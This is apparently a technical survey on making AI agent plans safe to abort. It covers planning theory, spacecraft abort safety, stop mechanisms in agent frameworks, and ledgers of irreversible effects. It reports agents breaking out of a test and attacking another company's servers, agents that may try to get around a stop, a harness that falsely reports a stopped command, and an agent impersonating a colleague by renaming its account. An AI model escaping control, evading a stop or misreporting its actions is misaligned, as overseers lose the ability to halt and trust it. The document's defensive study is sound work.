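With finitely many states and a worst-case environment, a guarantee that safety can be forced eventually always implies a limit on the number of steps needed. It therefore gives an operator a bound on how long the agent can take, even though "eventually" doesn't specify one.

The proof uses the backward recursion for deadlines, which starts with the safe set and adds a layer of states in each round. From layer *i*, the agent can force safety within *i* steps. From a state outside every layer, each permitted action has some disturbance that either breaks a safety rule or leads to another state outside the layers. A hostile environment can choose such a disturbance every time, so the agent can force safety only from states in the layers. Each round adds at least one state until the growth ends, so if *N* states lie outside the safe set, the agent needs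 at most *N* steps.

*Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound for games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. In the migration, four states lie outside the safe set, so four steps are always enough where safety can be forced. The frozen and deleted states need only one step each, but one of those steps takes 40 minutes. The theorem guarantees that some deadline can be met, but it may not be the one the operators want. For a model with a trillion states, the general bound of a trillion steps is useless, and engineers have to compute the layers to find the real bound.

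With infinitely many states, an abort can be certain to run without any fixed limit on how long it waits. For example, an abort may have to join a queue of jobs that can be any finite length. If one job finishes every minute, the abort will eventually run, but for any number of minutes, some queue takes longer.

### Fair environments and plans that retry

The agent that shares its lock with another team fails the worst-case test because the lock might be busy every time. Many planning programs exclude that possibility by assuming fairness, meaning that if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, every possible outcome occurs infinitely often. Trying once a minute must then eventually succeed, so it counts as a solution. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) describes such strong cyclic plans as iterative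 trial and error.

*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) explains that strong plans, which succeed however the environment reacts, are the strong cyclic plans that never visit a state twice. A strong plan therefore can't take more steps than there are states. A plan that retries has no such bound, because it can repeat its loop any number of times. Fairness restricts only infinite runs, so a thousand failures in a row don't violate it.

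The fairness assumption also does not account for how likely each attempt is to succeed. Suppose the agent's attempts to withdraw the lock request are independent, and it misses its deadline if 30 of them fail in a row. The chance of missing the deadline is about one in a billion if each attempt succeeds with probability one half, but 74% if each succeeds with probability 1%. Both cases satisfy the fairness assumption, so a planner that relies on it treats them alike.

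In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) measure the difference for plans that undo an action. They prove that the worst-case cost of undoing is finite exactly when the recovery policy contains no loop. In their example, a shopping agent has placed an order and has to get back to having the item in its cart. Returning a shipped item costs 10 units and every other action costs 1. After the return, the agent must search for the item and add it to the cart again, so undoing the order costs 12 units if nothing fails. But adding the item can fail, which sends the agent back to searching, so the worst-case cost has no limit.

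Calling off the purchase is easier than undoing the order because it doesn't require the item to be back in the agent's cart, and that requirement caused the loop. If the safe set includes every state without an open order, the agent only has to cancel the order or return the item, and the worst case costs 10 units.

Canonaco and colleagues also tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. Their search found recovery policies with a worst-case bound for 383 of them, and only retrying policies for another 506. All but two of the 506 come from a single problem domain, so the proportions may be very different in other domains. The search also left out some available actions, so bounded policies may exist for some of the 506.

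### Possibility plus fairness

In a system with finitely many states, the possibility property AG EF safe guarantees that every fair run reaches safety. A run is fair if it takes every transition that is available infinitely often. The guarantee follows from a result in *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018), which proves that every fair run of such a system reaches the goal exactly when the goal is reachable from every state the system may enter.

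One direction holds because a system that can enter a state with no path to the goal may get stuck there. For the other direction, an endless fair run visits some state infinitely often, and some transition from that state leads one step closer to the goal. By fairness, the run takes that transition infinitely often, so it also visits a closer state infinitely often. Repeating the argument shows that the run reaches the goal.

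The theorem assumes that the agent's choices are fair, as well as the environment's. A robot that could leave a tunnel but always drives another lap violates this assumption, and nothing compels it to do otherwise. To use the theorem for an abort, engineers should first fix the backup policy and then check that safety remains reachable from every state that policy may enter. The fairness assumption then has to hold only for the environment.

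Whether fairness holds is a factual question. Van Glabbeek and Höfner argue that assuming it is unwarranted by default. In their example, Bob keeps phoning Alice, who may never pick up. They accept the assumption in special cases, such as checking a protocol that resends messages over an unreliable channel, where the purpose is to find faults in the protocol, not the channel. The default matters for the lock because, if the other team's program has crashed, retrying will never work, and the agent's first hundred failures look the same as they would if the lock were merely busy.

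Van Glabbeek and Höfner propose a milder assumption called justness. If some components of a system can act together, at least one of them will eventually act. Under this assumption, endless phone calls between Alice and Bob in London cannot stop a woman in Paris from eating her croissant. An abort that uses only the agent's own components will therefore eventually happen, but one that needs a shared lock may not.

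A planner can also treat some parts of the environment as fair and others as adversarial. *Flexible FOND Planning* lets engineers specify which actions are fair, and *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) describes plans that mix fair and adversarial actions. For the migration, engineers might treat dropped network messages as fair and the other team's use of the lock as adversarial.

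Restoring the deadline requires a limit on consecutive failures. Jacobs, Sakr and Zimmermann (2019), in *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems*, study programs that share a machine. They assume that each program gets a turn at least once in every *b* steps, and track this with counters. The same method works for the lock. If the other team guarantees that it will never be busy at more than four attempts in a row, the model can count the failures, and the fifth attempt must succeed. This removes the endless loop, so the agent can force safety within five minutes even in the worst case.

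Suppose an abort counts as complete only after two successful health checks in a row. If each check passes or fails at random, the abort completes with probability 1. But a sequence that alternates between pass and fail forever also satisfies the fairness assumption, since both outcomes occur infinitely often, and it never contains two passes in a row. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) shows that the two notions of fairness agree when the goal is to reach certain states but can differ for goals about sequences, and that the two had been confused in several published algorithms. In this example, recording the last result as part of the state and assuming fairness for the enlarged states removes the difference.

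### When the tests recommend opposite actions

Suppose the agent waiting for the dead lock can also restart the database server. The restart will either clear the lock and return the agent to idle, or corrupt the records. An agent that must avoid harm forever should keep waiting, while one that must reach the safe set should restart the server, since waiting will never get it there.

Some planners would choose the restart. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) presents a planner for best-effort policies, which guarantee reaching the goal wherever possible and elsewhere follow a path that may reach it. Such a policy always exists. The underlying principle is that an agent should not use a policy if another does at least as well in every environment and better in some. By that standard the restart beats waiting, because the only goal is to reach idle or done, so corrupted records and endless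 waiting count as the same failure.

A best-effort policy makes sense in the switching state, where no choice can guarantee that the records survive, but in the waiting state it risks records that are safe. Engineers can prevent this by removing every action that may lead out of the viability kernel before looking for a best-effort policy among the remaining actions. The agent would then wait, and a person could decide whether clearing the lock is worth the risk.

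### Matching the test to the request

An operator who says "hold everything while we look into this" needs harm to be avoidable for as long as the investigation takes. The waiting state is acceptable, and so is the frozen state if the agent may lift the freeze. An operator who says "call it off, there is no hurry" needs safety to be forceable, though a plan that retries may also be acceptable if someone has measured how often its attempts fail. If the company needs its database back by half past nine, only the test with a deadline is enough.

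Operators who no longer trust the agent, or who may lose contact with it, need a plan that causes no harm if the agent does nothing more. The other four tests depend on the agent doing something useful after the request. In the migration, operators could safely cut the agent off only while it is idle, waiting or done.

Being able to reach safety with luck is too weak a standard for any of these requests, but failing even that test is a serious warning, because no order to the agent can then end the plan. Someone with powers the agent lacks has to intervene, such as an administrator who can remove the dead lock.

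The tests also show when an agent should ask for human approval. Canonaco and colleagues suggest asking before any action whose reversal has no acceptable worst-case bound. For the migration, the agent should ask before it requests the lock and again before it starts the switch, since approval comes too late once it is in the switching state.

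## What must keep working after the agent is stopped?

In a control-invariant set, at every step some action avoids harm, and in a recoverable set, a backup policy leads to safety. Both guarantees assume that a controller keeps acting. If the backup policy runs on the agent's computer and the operators cut the power, they also shut down the controller needed to carry it out.

Which states are safe therefore depends on which actions remain. Let *V*(*U*) be the viability kernel when the only available actions are those in *U*. Taking actions away never makes an unsafe state safe. As long as doing nothing is always an option, the kernels are therefore nested:

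*V*(no control) ⊆ *V*(some actuators lost) ⊆ *V*(full control).

Actuators, such as brakes, turn commands into force. A car approaching a wall at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop with full braking. If a fault halves the braking force, it needs 80 m. If the brakes fail completely and nothing else slows the car, no distance is enough. A car 50 m from the wall can therefore stop in time with full braking, but not with half. Operators can safely switch off the agent driving it only when the car is stationary, unless a separate brake takes over.

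### Approaching a space station

A spacecraft whose thrusters fail keeps coasting and may hit the station it was approaching. In *Abort-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptic Orbits*, Aguilar Marsillach, Di Cairano and Weiss (2022) plan approaches for a craft, called the chaser, with this risk in mind. Far from the target, they require passive safety, meaning that if every thruster fails, the chaser must coast without entering a forbidden zone around the target for a set time. Very close to the target, passive safety is impossible, so they require active safety, where the chaser must be able to steer clear with its remaining thrusters if some fail.

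To find the states from which it can't, they start with the forbidden zone *S* and work backward. If *U* contains the commands that remain after a failure, then

*R*₀ = *S*

*R*ⱼ₊₁ = all *x* for which *f*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*ⱼ for every *u* in *U*.

From a state in *R*ⱼ, the chaser will be in the forbidden zone *j* steps later, whatever its thrusters do. The unsafe region combines these sets for every *j* up to a chosen horizon, every position of the target along its orbit and every failure the planner has to cover. After a total failure, the only command in *U* is zero thrust, so the computer runs the coasting motion backward.

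More remaining thrust never enlarges the sets *R*ⱼ. As Aguilar Marsillach, Di Cairano and Weiss (2020) point out in *Abort-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous in case of Partial Thrust Failure*, a planner that covers a failure leaving only thruster 8 therefore need not separately check one that leaves thrusters 7 and 8.

The computer calculates the unsafe region before the flight. During the approach, the planner plans a few minutes ahead and updates its plan every 30 seconds. The unsafe region has an irregular shape, so for each point of the previous plan, the planner places a flat boundary between that point and the nearest unsafe sets. The new plan must stay on the safe side of these boundaries. If the planner finds no new plan, the chaser is still outside the unsafe region and can begin an abort.

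### What the precaution costs

In a simulation of passive safety, a 4,000 kg chaser started 5 km from its target. The forbidden zone was an ellipsoid reaching 2 km ahead of the target and 2 km behind it. Without the safety requirement, the approach took a total speed change (a standard measure of fuel use) of 13.4 m/s, but if the thrusters had failed at certain points, the chaser would have coasted into the zone. With the requirement, coasting was safe for three orbits, more than five hours, but the approach took 20.6 m/s, about 54% more.

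A plan may start in an unsafe state. Aguilar Marsillach, Di Cairano and Weiss (2020) report in *Fail-safe Rendezvous Control on Elliptic Orbits using Reachable Sets*, an earlier version of this work, that the chaser started inside the unsafe region. The controller steered it out almost immediately, but a total failure before then would have sent it into the forbidden zone.

The planner's model leaves out the flattening of the Earth and the pull of the sun and moon. When Aguilar Marsillach and colleagues added these to 55 simulated approaches and cut all thrust near the edge of the zone, the chaser drifted into the zone in three of them, though it stayed near the edge, kilometers from the target. Enlarging the unsafe sets by a factor of 1.1 prevented all three entries, but they chose that factor by trial and did not prove it is always enough.

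Two further tests of active safety used a forbidden cube 40 m wide around the target. In one, a single thruster out of eight failed after four minutes. An ordinary planner had only kept the chaser itself out of the cube, and after the failure the chaser could no longer avoid entering it, even at full thrust. With the safe planner, the chaser could still stay out. The result was the same in the other test, where seven thrusters failed. One thruster can change the chaser's speed by only 5 mm/s each second, so, ignoring orbital effects, it would need 400 m to cancel a speed of 2 m/s.

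The safe flights used 5.8 m/s instead of 2.8 m/s in the first test and 1.8 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s in the second. Both flights that used less ended up in the forbidden cube, so these figures don't measure how much more the precaution would require on a flight without failures.

In a simulated mission to the International Space Station, the planner began with passive safety and switched to active safety close to the station. It dropped the safety constraints for the final approach because docking requires contact, so the guarantee does not cover that part of the plan.

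### A gap in the guarantee for partial failures

After a partial failure, the recursion can miss unsafe states. Suppose a cart has to move one or two squares forward at each step, and squares 2 and 3 are forbidden. From square 0, the cart lands either on square 2, or on square 1 and then on square 2 or 3. It can't avoid landing on a forbidden square, but there is no single step at which it is certain to be on one, because it may be on square 1 after one step and on square 4 after two.

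Each *R*ⱼ contains only states from which the violation is certain at step *j*, so none of them contains square 0. The published proof wrongly assumes that when every sequence of commands from a state leads to a violation, the violation occurs at the same step in each. The deletion procedure for the viability kernel doesn't have this problem. It deletes square 1 in the first round and square 0 in the second.

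Passive safety is unaffected, because without thrust there is only one path. The evidence for active safety comes from simulations with only one thruster working, in which an abort succeeded from every randomly chosen state outside the unsafe region. This suggests the gap may matter little for the chaser, but it does not replace the proof.

### Coasting clear or steering clear

A passively safe chaser that has lost its thrusters needs no working computer or sensor to stay clear. An active abort needs the remaining thrusters to work, along with the computer that chooses the maneuver and the system that keeps the chaser pointed correctly, which the calculation assumes is intact. An operator who shuts down a misbehaving flight computer can therefore rely only on passive safety, unless a second computer can fly the abort.

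Passive safety usually covers only a fixed period. Starek, Schmerling and colleagues, in *Fast, Safe, Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Motion Planning Under Clohessy–Wiltshire–Hill Dynamics*, object that such a guarantee does not cover later times and may overlook ways to save the mission. Their planner uses only states from which a single burn can put the chaser into a circular orbit that, under a simplified model of orbital motion, stays clear of the target forever. The burn must be possible even if certain thrusters have failed. This kind of abort needs a working controller for only a short time, because after the burn the chaser can coast safely without one.

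### Software that keeps going

A software agent may also have started a program, queued a payment or ordered several actions at once, and these can continue after the agent has stopped. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether six widely used agent frameworks prevent this. Khan sets four conditions, which apply at the moment an action can no longer be called back, such as when a tool hands over an email for delivery.

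| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| While the agent waits for approval, none of its controlled actions takes effect | Failed in all five frameworks that ask for approval beforehand |
| A rejected action never takes effect | Failed in the same five |
| After a pause, each action takes effect at most once | Failed in two of the five frameworks tested |
| After a reported cancellation or timeout, no further action takes effect | Failed in all six for at least one kind of cancellation |

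The tests used tiny programs without a language model, so only the framework could cause a failure. Khan considers the first failure and the rejection failure that follows from it the most serious. An agent starts two actions in the same step, and one of them triggers a request for approval. The framework pauses that branch, but the other action, such as sending an email, takes effect while the operator is still deciding. If the operator then rejects the request, the email has already been sent.

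In the LangGraph framework, a pause for approval takes effect only from the next step on. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows, it held back all 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps but none of the 577 that ran in the same step as the approval request.

Khan also let four language models choose the actions, in three tasks selected because they tend to cause the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the pause. This happened every time a model requested the critical combination of actions, as the earlier tests would predict. How often models request it is uncertain. GPT-4o did in 44% of its runs, and a DeepSeek model never did. In customer-service tasks that Khan had not written, the combination did not occur in any of 71 relevant cases, although GPT-4o sometimes requested two important changes at once. The failure rate in everyday use is therefore probably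 much lower than 215 in 1,200, but it depends on which actions the model tends to request, because the framework does not prevent the failure.

Cancellation can fail because the order never reaches the running job. Khan tested this on Temporal, a platform that records the progress of long jobs so that they survive crashes. A job that regularly reported to the server received the cancellation and did nothing further. An otherwise identical job that did not report completed its action after the cancellation.

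*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) examines the harness, the program around a language model that runs its commands and handles the stop button. Joshi's rules require that after a stop, no new tool or model request starts, open approval requests close, and any helper agents stop too. Joshi's own harness passed its tests of these three rules but failed on another, which requires the harness to give the model only true information afterward.

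When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and had its full effect in all three runs. In another test, the harness reported that a command had exceeded its three-second limit, but the command continued and finished. Killing the whole harness did end the running command, also in all three runs. These are a few runs on one harness, tested by its own builder, but they show that a harness can report a successful stop while the command is still running.

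### A gate outside the agent

Suppose the actions in a step run in parallel and an approval request pauses only its own branch. Khan argues that either the other actions wait until the operator has decided, one of them takes effect before the operator can stop it, or something outside the step's schedule has to admit each action before it takes effect.

Khan's repair, SoundGate, takes the third course. It is a small separate program that must give permission before any tool can act. It holds actions that need approval and refuses those that the operator has rejected, repeats of an action it has already released, and everything from a cancelled run. The agent's framework may still start actions at the wrong time, but they can't take effect unless SoundGate releases them. When Khan routed the actions in the 1,200 runs through it, none took effect without permission. In 20 customer-service conversations,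 it released all 20 legitimate changes, with a typical delay of about a millisecond.

The guarantee covers only tools that check with the gate before acting, so a tool that a programmer forgets to connect can act freely. Khan therefore had the operating system block the tools' network connections to everything except the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly. Tools that act through shared files or other local channels need further restrictions. The gate also cannot recall an action it has already released. If the gate itself goes down, the tools must not act, which interrupts legitimate work too.

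SoundGate enforces a stop but does not carry out an abort. Suppose operators cancel the database migration after the agent has frozen changes to the customer records. The gate would block every further action from that run, including the command that lifts the freeze, so an hour later the company would be losing orders. The abort has to run separately, with its own permission to act.

### More than one place to stop

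A gate of this kind covers one organization's tools, but an agent's work may pass through several organizations. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares an escalator, which anyone can stop with one button, with process plants, whose parts have to shut down in sequence, and with railways, where a stop affects a whole network. AI agents add further difficulties because several parties each control only part of the system, so halting one part may not halt the rest, and because the agent may try to get around the stop.

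For the database migration, the possible places to stop include the company that runs the language model, the harness, the server where the copying program runs, the service that issues passwords, and the database itself. Stopping the model prevents new decisions but does not end the copying. Revoking the agent's password protects the database from its new commands but may also prevent the agent from lifting the freeze.

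Sometimes only the target of an agent's actions can respond in time. Perez describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain stop capability at each site where someone can halt an agent, along with emergency powers to order infrastructure-level stops. Current law is far from this. Among forty AI governance instruments from five jurisdictions, Perez found seven with binding requirements on stopping. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may resume.

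Adding places where an agent can be stopped also adds ways to stop it in the wrong order. If the server administrator ends the copying program while the database is frozen, someone still has to lift the freeze. So a requirement that the agent can be stopped at each site must also come with a plan for what the other sites do next.

### Adding pending effects to the state

In the models so far, the next state depends on the current state, the agent's action and a disturbance. For a stopped agent, the state also needs a list *p* of pending effects, which are actions that the agent has ordered but that have not yet taken effect. After the stop, the agent adds nothing to the list, but items already on it may take effect at any time and in any order. The model can treat their timing as a disturbance. If *v* is an action by whatever survives the stop, then

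next (*x*, *p*) = *F*(*x*, *p*, *v*, *w*),

where the disturbance *w* now also determines which pending effects occur.

Suppose an account holds $1,000 and must not be overdrawn. An agent has queued three payments of $400 and plans to move $500 from savings before the last one goes out. If the agent keeps running, the account would end with $300. If the operators switch it off before the transfer, all three payments may go out and overdraw the account by $200. The balance at the moment of the stop is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which payments are queued and whether anything is left that can act on them.

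There are two ways to make this plan safe to stop. The agent can move the $500 first and queue the payments afterward. Every state is then safe without further control, as on a passively safe approach, but the payments start later or the money leaves savings sooner. Or a payment service that survives the stop can cancel the third payment or make the transfer itself. This is like an active abort, and it works only if the service acts before the last payment has left.

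With pending effects in the state, the deadline condition for a plan that must survive the agent's shutdown becomes:

*From every* (*x*, *p*) *that the plan may reach, the surviving mechanism has a policy that brings the system to the safe set within* T*, without breaking a safety rule on the way, whichever pending effects occur and in whatever order.*

The safe set must also reflect the list. A normal account balance is not a safe end state if a payment still in the queue would overdraw the account. If nothing keeps working after the stop, there is no *v* to choose, and the plan must stay in states that are safe without control.

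The surviving mechanism also needs a record of pending actions. Joshi requires a harness to log every action with side effects before starting it. If the harness crashes, the log may show an action with no recorded result, which the harness then marks "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Until somebody checks, the abort has to work whether or not the action took effect. With ten such actions, there are up to 1,024 combinations of outcomes. If the harness logged each action only afterward, some actions might be missing from the log, and an abort based on it could leave them unhandled.

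The surviving mechanism can sometimes be very simple. In the migration, the database could lift the freeze by itself after 30 minutes unless the agent renews it. The copying fits within that time and a freeze of that length does no harm, so the agent could safely stop acting while the database is frozen. The self-replicating machines that paint the car could likewise switch themselves off unless they regularly receive a signal to continue.

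Once the agent has deleted the old database, some records exist only in temporary storage. A timer is no longer enough, because something has to spend 40 minutes writing those records to the new database. A separate program could do this if it has the list of remaining records, its own password and a server that stays on when the agent's is shut down. The operators have to leave that program running when they stop everything else, so they need to know beforehand which program it is and be sure the agent can't alter it.

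## What counts as a safe state when some actions cannot be undone?

The deadline and possibility readings start from a safe set already chosen by someone, and invariance likewise depends on the chosen constraint set. A proof that an agent can always reach the safe set does not show that anyone would want to end up there.

Whether a plan can be aborted depends on which states count as safe, even when the plan, the model and the method of proof stay the same. Suppose a company has $10,000 and asks a software agent to pay ten suppliers $1,000 each, but a manager calls off the job after the fourth payment. If the safe set contains every state in which the agent has no payment in progress, the abort is already complete. If it contains only the state with the original balance, the abort may be impossible, because the suppliers may keep the money.

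### Back to the start, good enough, or as if it had never begun

Suppose five of the payments are instant transfers, which the bank cannot recall, and five are ordinary transfers, which it will recall until 5 p.m. for a fee of $25 each. The agent alternates between them, starting with an instant one, so two of each have gone out when the manager calls off the job.

The strictest safe set contains only the exact starting state. The agent can never return to it after the first instant transfer. Even an ordinary transfer prevents an exact return, because the fee is lost. Colombo and Pace point out in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of how software recovers from errors, that even without a fee, an account that has sent money and received it back differs from one that never took part in a transfer. If the state includes the date and time, no plan can return to its start.

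Engineers can leave the clock and the bank statement out of the comparison, but the starting state may still be the wrong target. If a customer deposits $500 while the agent is working, restoring the old balance would erase that deposit.

A looser safe set contains every acceptable state, for example all states in which the account isn't overdrawn and no payment is pending. This is easy to check because it depends only on the current state. But the agent would also meet this condition after paying all ten suppliers, or after sending $9,000 to a thief.

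A third possibility is to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the plan, as Yudkowsky's phrase "low net impact" suggests. If *x*ₜ is the actual state at time *t*, and *y*ₜ is the state at the same time if the plan had never begun, the condition is

*d*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) ≤ *ε*,

where *d* measures how much the difference matters and *ε* is the largest difference anyone will tolerate. The customer's $500 is in both states, so it does not count against the agent.

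No set of ordinary states can express this condition. Suppose the account holds $8,000. In one history, the agent sent two instant transfers totaling $2,000. In another, the agent never started, and the company paid its usual $2,000 rent. Both histories end in the same state, but the agent made a $2,000 difference only in the first. A set either contains that state or doesn't, so it cannot accept one history and reject the other.

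Nobody can observe *y*ₜ, either. Estimating it requires a model of what other people would have done without the agent's actions, since they may have reacted to them. Colombo and Pace describe a transfer of 100 euros into an account, followed by a transfer of 90 euros out that may succeed only because of the first. If the account was empty before, taking back the 100 euros leaves it 90 euros overdrawn. Without the incoming transfer, the outgoing one would have failed and the balance would be zero. To match that history, somebody would also have to reverse the outgoing transfer, which another person made.

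Database theory has a strict version of this comparison. Canceling a transaction is exact if everyone else's work ends in a state it could have reached without that transaction. If other programs have only added to or subtracted from a balance, reversing the addition of the 100 euros by subtracting them is exact, because the order of additions and subtractions doesn't matter. If another program has made a decision based on the balance, the cancellation may not be exact.

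### A ledger of outstanding effects

The repair is to put the relevant part of the history into the state. Alongside *x*, the model keeps a ledger *ℓ* of effects that the agent has caused and nobody has reversed. Each action with a lasting effect adds an entry. Reversing the effect removes the entry, and an incomplete reversal replaces it with whatever remains, such as a fee. The safe set then consists of pairs:

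*S* = all (*x*, *ℓ*) for which *x* is acceptable and *H*(*ℓ*) ≤ *L*,

where *H* is the total harm of the entries and *L* is the limit. A running total of spilled oil works the same way, and the earlier methods for computing recoverable sets apply to the pairs without change. Payments still waiting to go out belong in the list of pending effects, not in the ledger.

The two histories that ended with $8,000 are now different states, because one has two $1,000 entries in its ledger and the other has none.

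Suppose the limit is $2,500. The table shows the ledger when the manager calls off the payments and again after the bank has recalled the ordinary transfers.

| Effect | At the abort order | After the recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Two instant transfers | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Two ordinary transfers | $2,000 | $50 in fees |
| Six payments never sent | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $4,000 | $2,050 |

The abort succeeds, with $7,950 in the account. If the manager had waited until after the fifth payment, which was also instant, the lowest possible total would have been $3,050, which is over the limit. The recalls also have to happen by 5 p.m. After that, all four payments are final and the total stays at $4,000, even though the agent has done nothing more.

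The harm of each entry depends on why the manager called off the job. If the invoices were forged, every payment is a loss of $1,000. If the company owes the money anyway and the manager only wanted to check its cash, paying early may cost a few dollars in interest. The same ledger can therefore be within the limit or over it, depending on the manager's reason.

A ledger is only a substitute for comparing histories, because it lists the effects that the model attributes to the agent but not their consequences, unless engineers add them. For example, it may list a payment but omit the goods that the supplier ships after receiving it.

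According to Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agent frameworks often don't record which effects an agent has already released, and an agent restored from an earlier checkpoint can repeat a payment. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question over the company chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Resetting the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back. If a ledger entry had contained the old name, whoever carried out the abort would have known what to restore.

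Wang and colleagues also used a language model to label 95 failed runs. It classified 35 as runs in which restoring the agent's own state would have been enough. It classified another 56 as runs in which the restored agent would have repeated the error, because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule. None of the 95 runs changed a third-party system, so restoring the agent would probably suffice less often for agents that send money or messages. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the model placed the origin of the error within one step of that mistake 59% of the time. People have not yet checked a sample of the model's other labels, such as those about restoring an agent.

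### A hundred aborted starts

Even with a ledger, a series of successful aborts can add up to serious harm. Suppose the agent sends two ordinary transfers, the manager calls off the job, and the bank recalls both. The fees come to $50, far below the limit of $2,500. If this happens every day for a hundred days, the company loses $5,000, twice the limit, although every abort ends in the safe set.

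This can happen if each run begins with an empty ledger. Comparing the outcome with "never having begun" has the same flaw if the phrase refers only to the latest run, because the baseline then already includes the losses from earlier runs. The temporal-logic formulas do not rule this out either, since an endless series of starts and aborts satisfies GF safe, which requires only that the system return to a safe state again and again.

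Canceling an order or recalling a payment for a fee always causes a loss, so the losses cannot average out. If each cycle causes a loss of at least *c*, then *n* cycles cause a total loss of at least *nc*. The loss need not be financial. A customer might tolerate one mistaken notice followed by a correction, but not a hundred mornings with both.

The solution is to carry the ledger over from one run to the next. Let *h* be the harm already in it and *m* the most that an abort could add at any step of the next run. The agent may start only if

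*h* + *m* ≤ *L*.

If *m* is $50, the company can afford fifty aborted runs, and the agent is not allowed to start a fifty-first. Somebody then has to either change the plan or write off the loss and clear the ledger. A company may want two limits, one for a single abort and another for all aborts in a month.

### Reversible actions and compensating steps

In classical planning models, a state is a collection of facts, and an action adds some facts and deletes others. Researchers in the field have formalized what it means to undo an action by returning to the exact earlier state. According to the summary of this work in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the state from before it.

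In a model without disturbances, requiring every action to be reversible is the same as requiring AG EF start, where "start" is the exact starting state. This is the possibility reading with the strictest safe set, since only the starting state counts as safe. If the agent can reverse each action, it can return to the start by undoing its actions one at a time. Conversely, if it can always return to the start, it can reverse any action by going back there and repeating the steps that came before that action.

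What counts as a safe state depends partly on which facts the model includes. If a model records only whether a message is in the recipient's mailbox, an agent that can delete the message can undo sending it in the model, even though the recipient may already have read it.

A database job that takes days, such as booking every part of a trip, can't keep all the records it uses locked until it finishes. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into a "saga", a sequence of short transactions *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each with a compensating transaction *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ. If the job fails after *T*ₖ, the system runs *C*ₖ, …, *C*₁. Other programs can see the result of each transaction as soon as it ends, and may act on that result before the saga is over.

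If the ten payments formed a saga, an abort after the fourth would run the compensations *C*₄, *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁. But payments 1 and 3 were instant transfers, so *C*₁ and *C*₃ do not exist. *Compensating Transactions*, a University of Washington teaching slide, recommends a compensation for every type of transaction, but gives certain money transfers and firing a missile as examples that cannot be fully compensated.

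Colombo and Pace distinguish compensation from rollback. A perfect rollback leaves no evidence of the action or of its reversal, whereas compensation leaves both on record. If a shop sends goods to the wrong address, for example, it has to bring them back and ship them again.

They also describe three ways in which a system can lose the ability to roll back an action:

- **Someone outside the system becomes involved.** A bookshop can roll back an order on its own computers until it books a shipping agent, whose systems it does not control.
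- **Engineers discard the recovery data.** Keeping it for the whole of a long job may cost too much.
- **An accident damages the recovery data.** The action itself has not changed, but the system no longer has what it needs to undo it.

An action that was reversible when the agent took it may become irreversible later, so the ledger should record how long each way of undoing an effect will remain available.

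### Classifying the actions of language-model agents

Zhai and colleagues adapt these ideas to AI agents. They add a class for actions that only read information, which they call idempotent. Each class leaves something different in the ledger after an abort:

| Class | Example | What remains after an abort |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Querying a database | Nothing |
| Reversible | Creating a file, then deleting it | Nothing |
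| Compensable | Booking a ticket, then canceling it for a fee | The fee |
| Irreversible | A settled payment | The whole effect |

From these definitions, Zhai and colleagues conclude that if a compensable action conflicts with the user's new wishes, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. If an irreversible action conflicts with them, no algorithm can satisfy them fully. A better planner or a more capable model can't help once the action has been taken, but improving the tools can, for example by adding a way to cancel to a booking service.

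Their program, the Revision Absorber, handles users who change their minds partway through a task. It looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, undoes what it can from that point on, and makes a new plan. The researchers tested it on simulated event planning, travel booking and report publishing, using the language model DeepSeek-V3. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

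The Revision Absorber scored 3.07 on average, about the same as undoing everything and starting again (3.17), but it discarded only 0.78 completed steps per run instead of 11.41. An agent that knew the final instructions from the beginning scored 3.79.

The runs in which the user canceled a requirement are the closest to an abort. In those runs, the Revision Absorber scored 2.94, barely more than an agent that added the cancellation to its instructions and carried on (2.80). An agent that started again scored 3.46, and one that knew about the cancellation from the beginning scored 4.94. The large gap between that last score and the others fits the claim that some losses are unavoidable once an agent has acted, but the agents' own mistakes may also have contributed to it.

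POLAR applies a similar classification before the agent acts. For each tool that can change something, a person writes down how to undo its effects. POLAR uses these rules to look for a sequence of undoing steps and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensation scores less depending on what it loses, and an irreversible action scores 0. The sequence gets the lowest score among its steps. The tested version refuses the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80.

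POLAR counts only the weakest step, so its score would not reflect accumulated harm. One cancellation with a small loss scores 0.855, and a hundred of them would score the same. A ledger that adds up the losses would distinguish the two cases.

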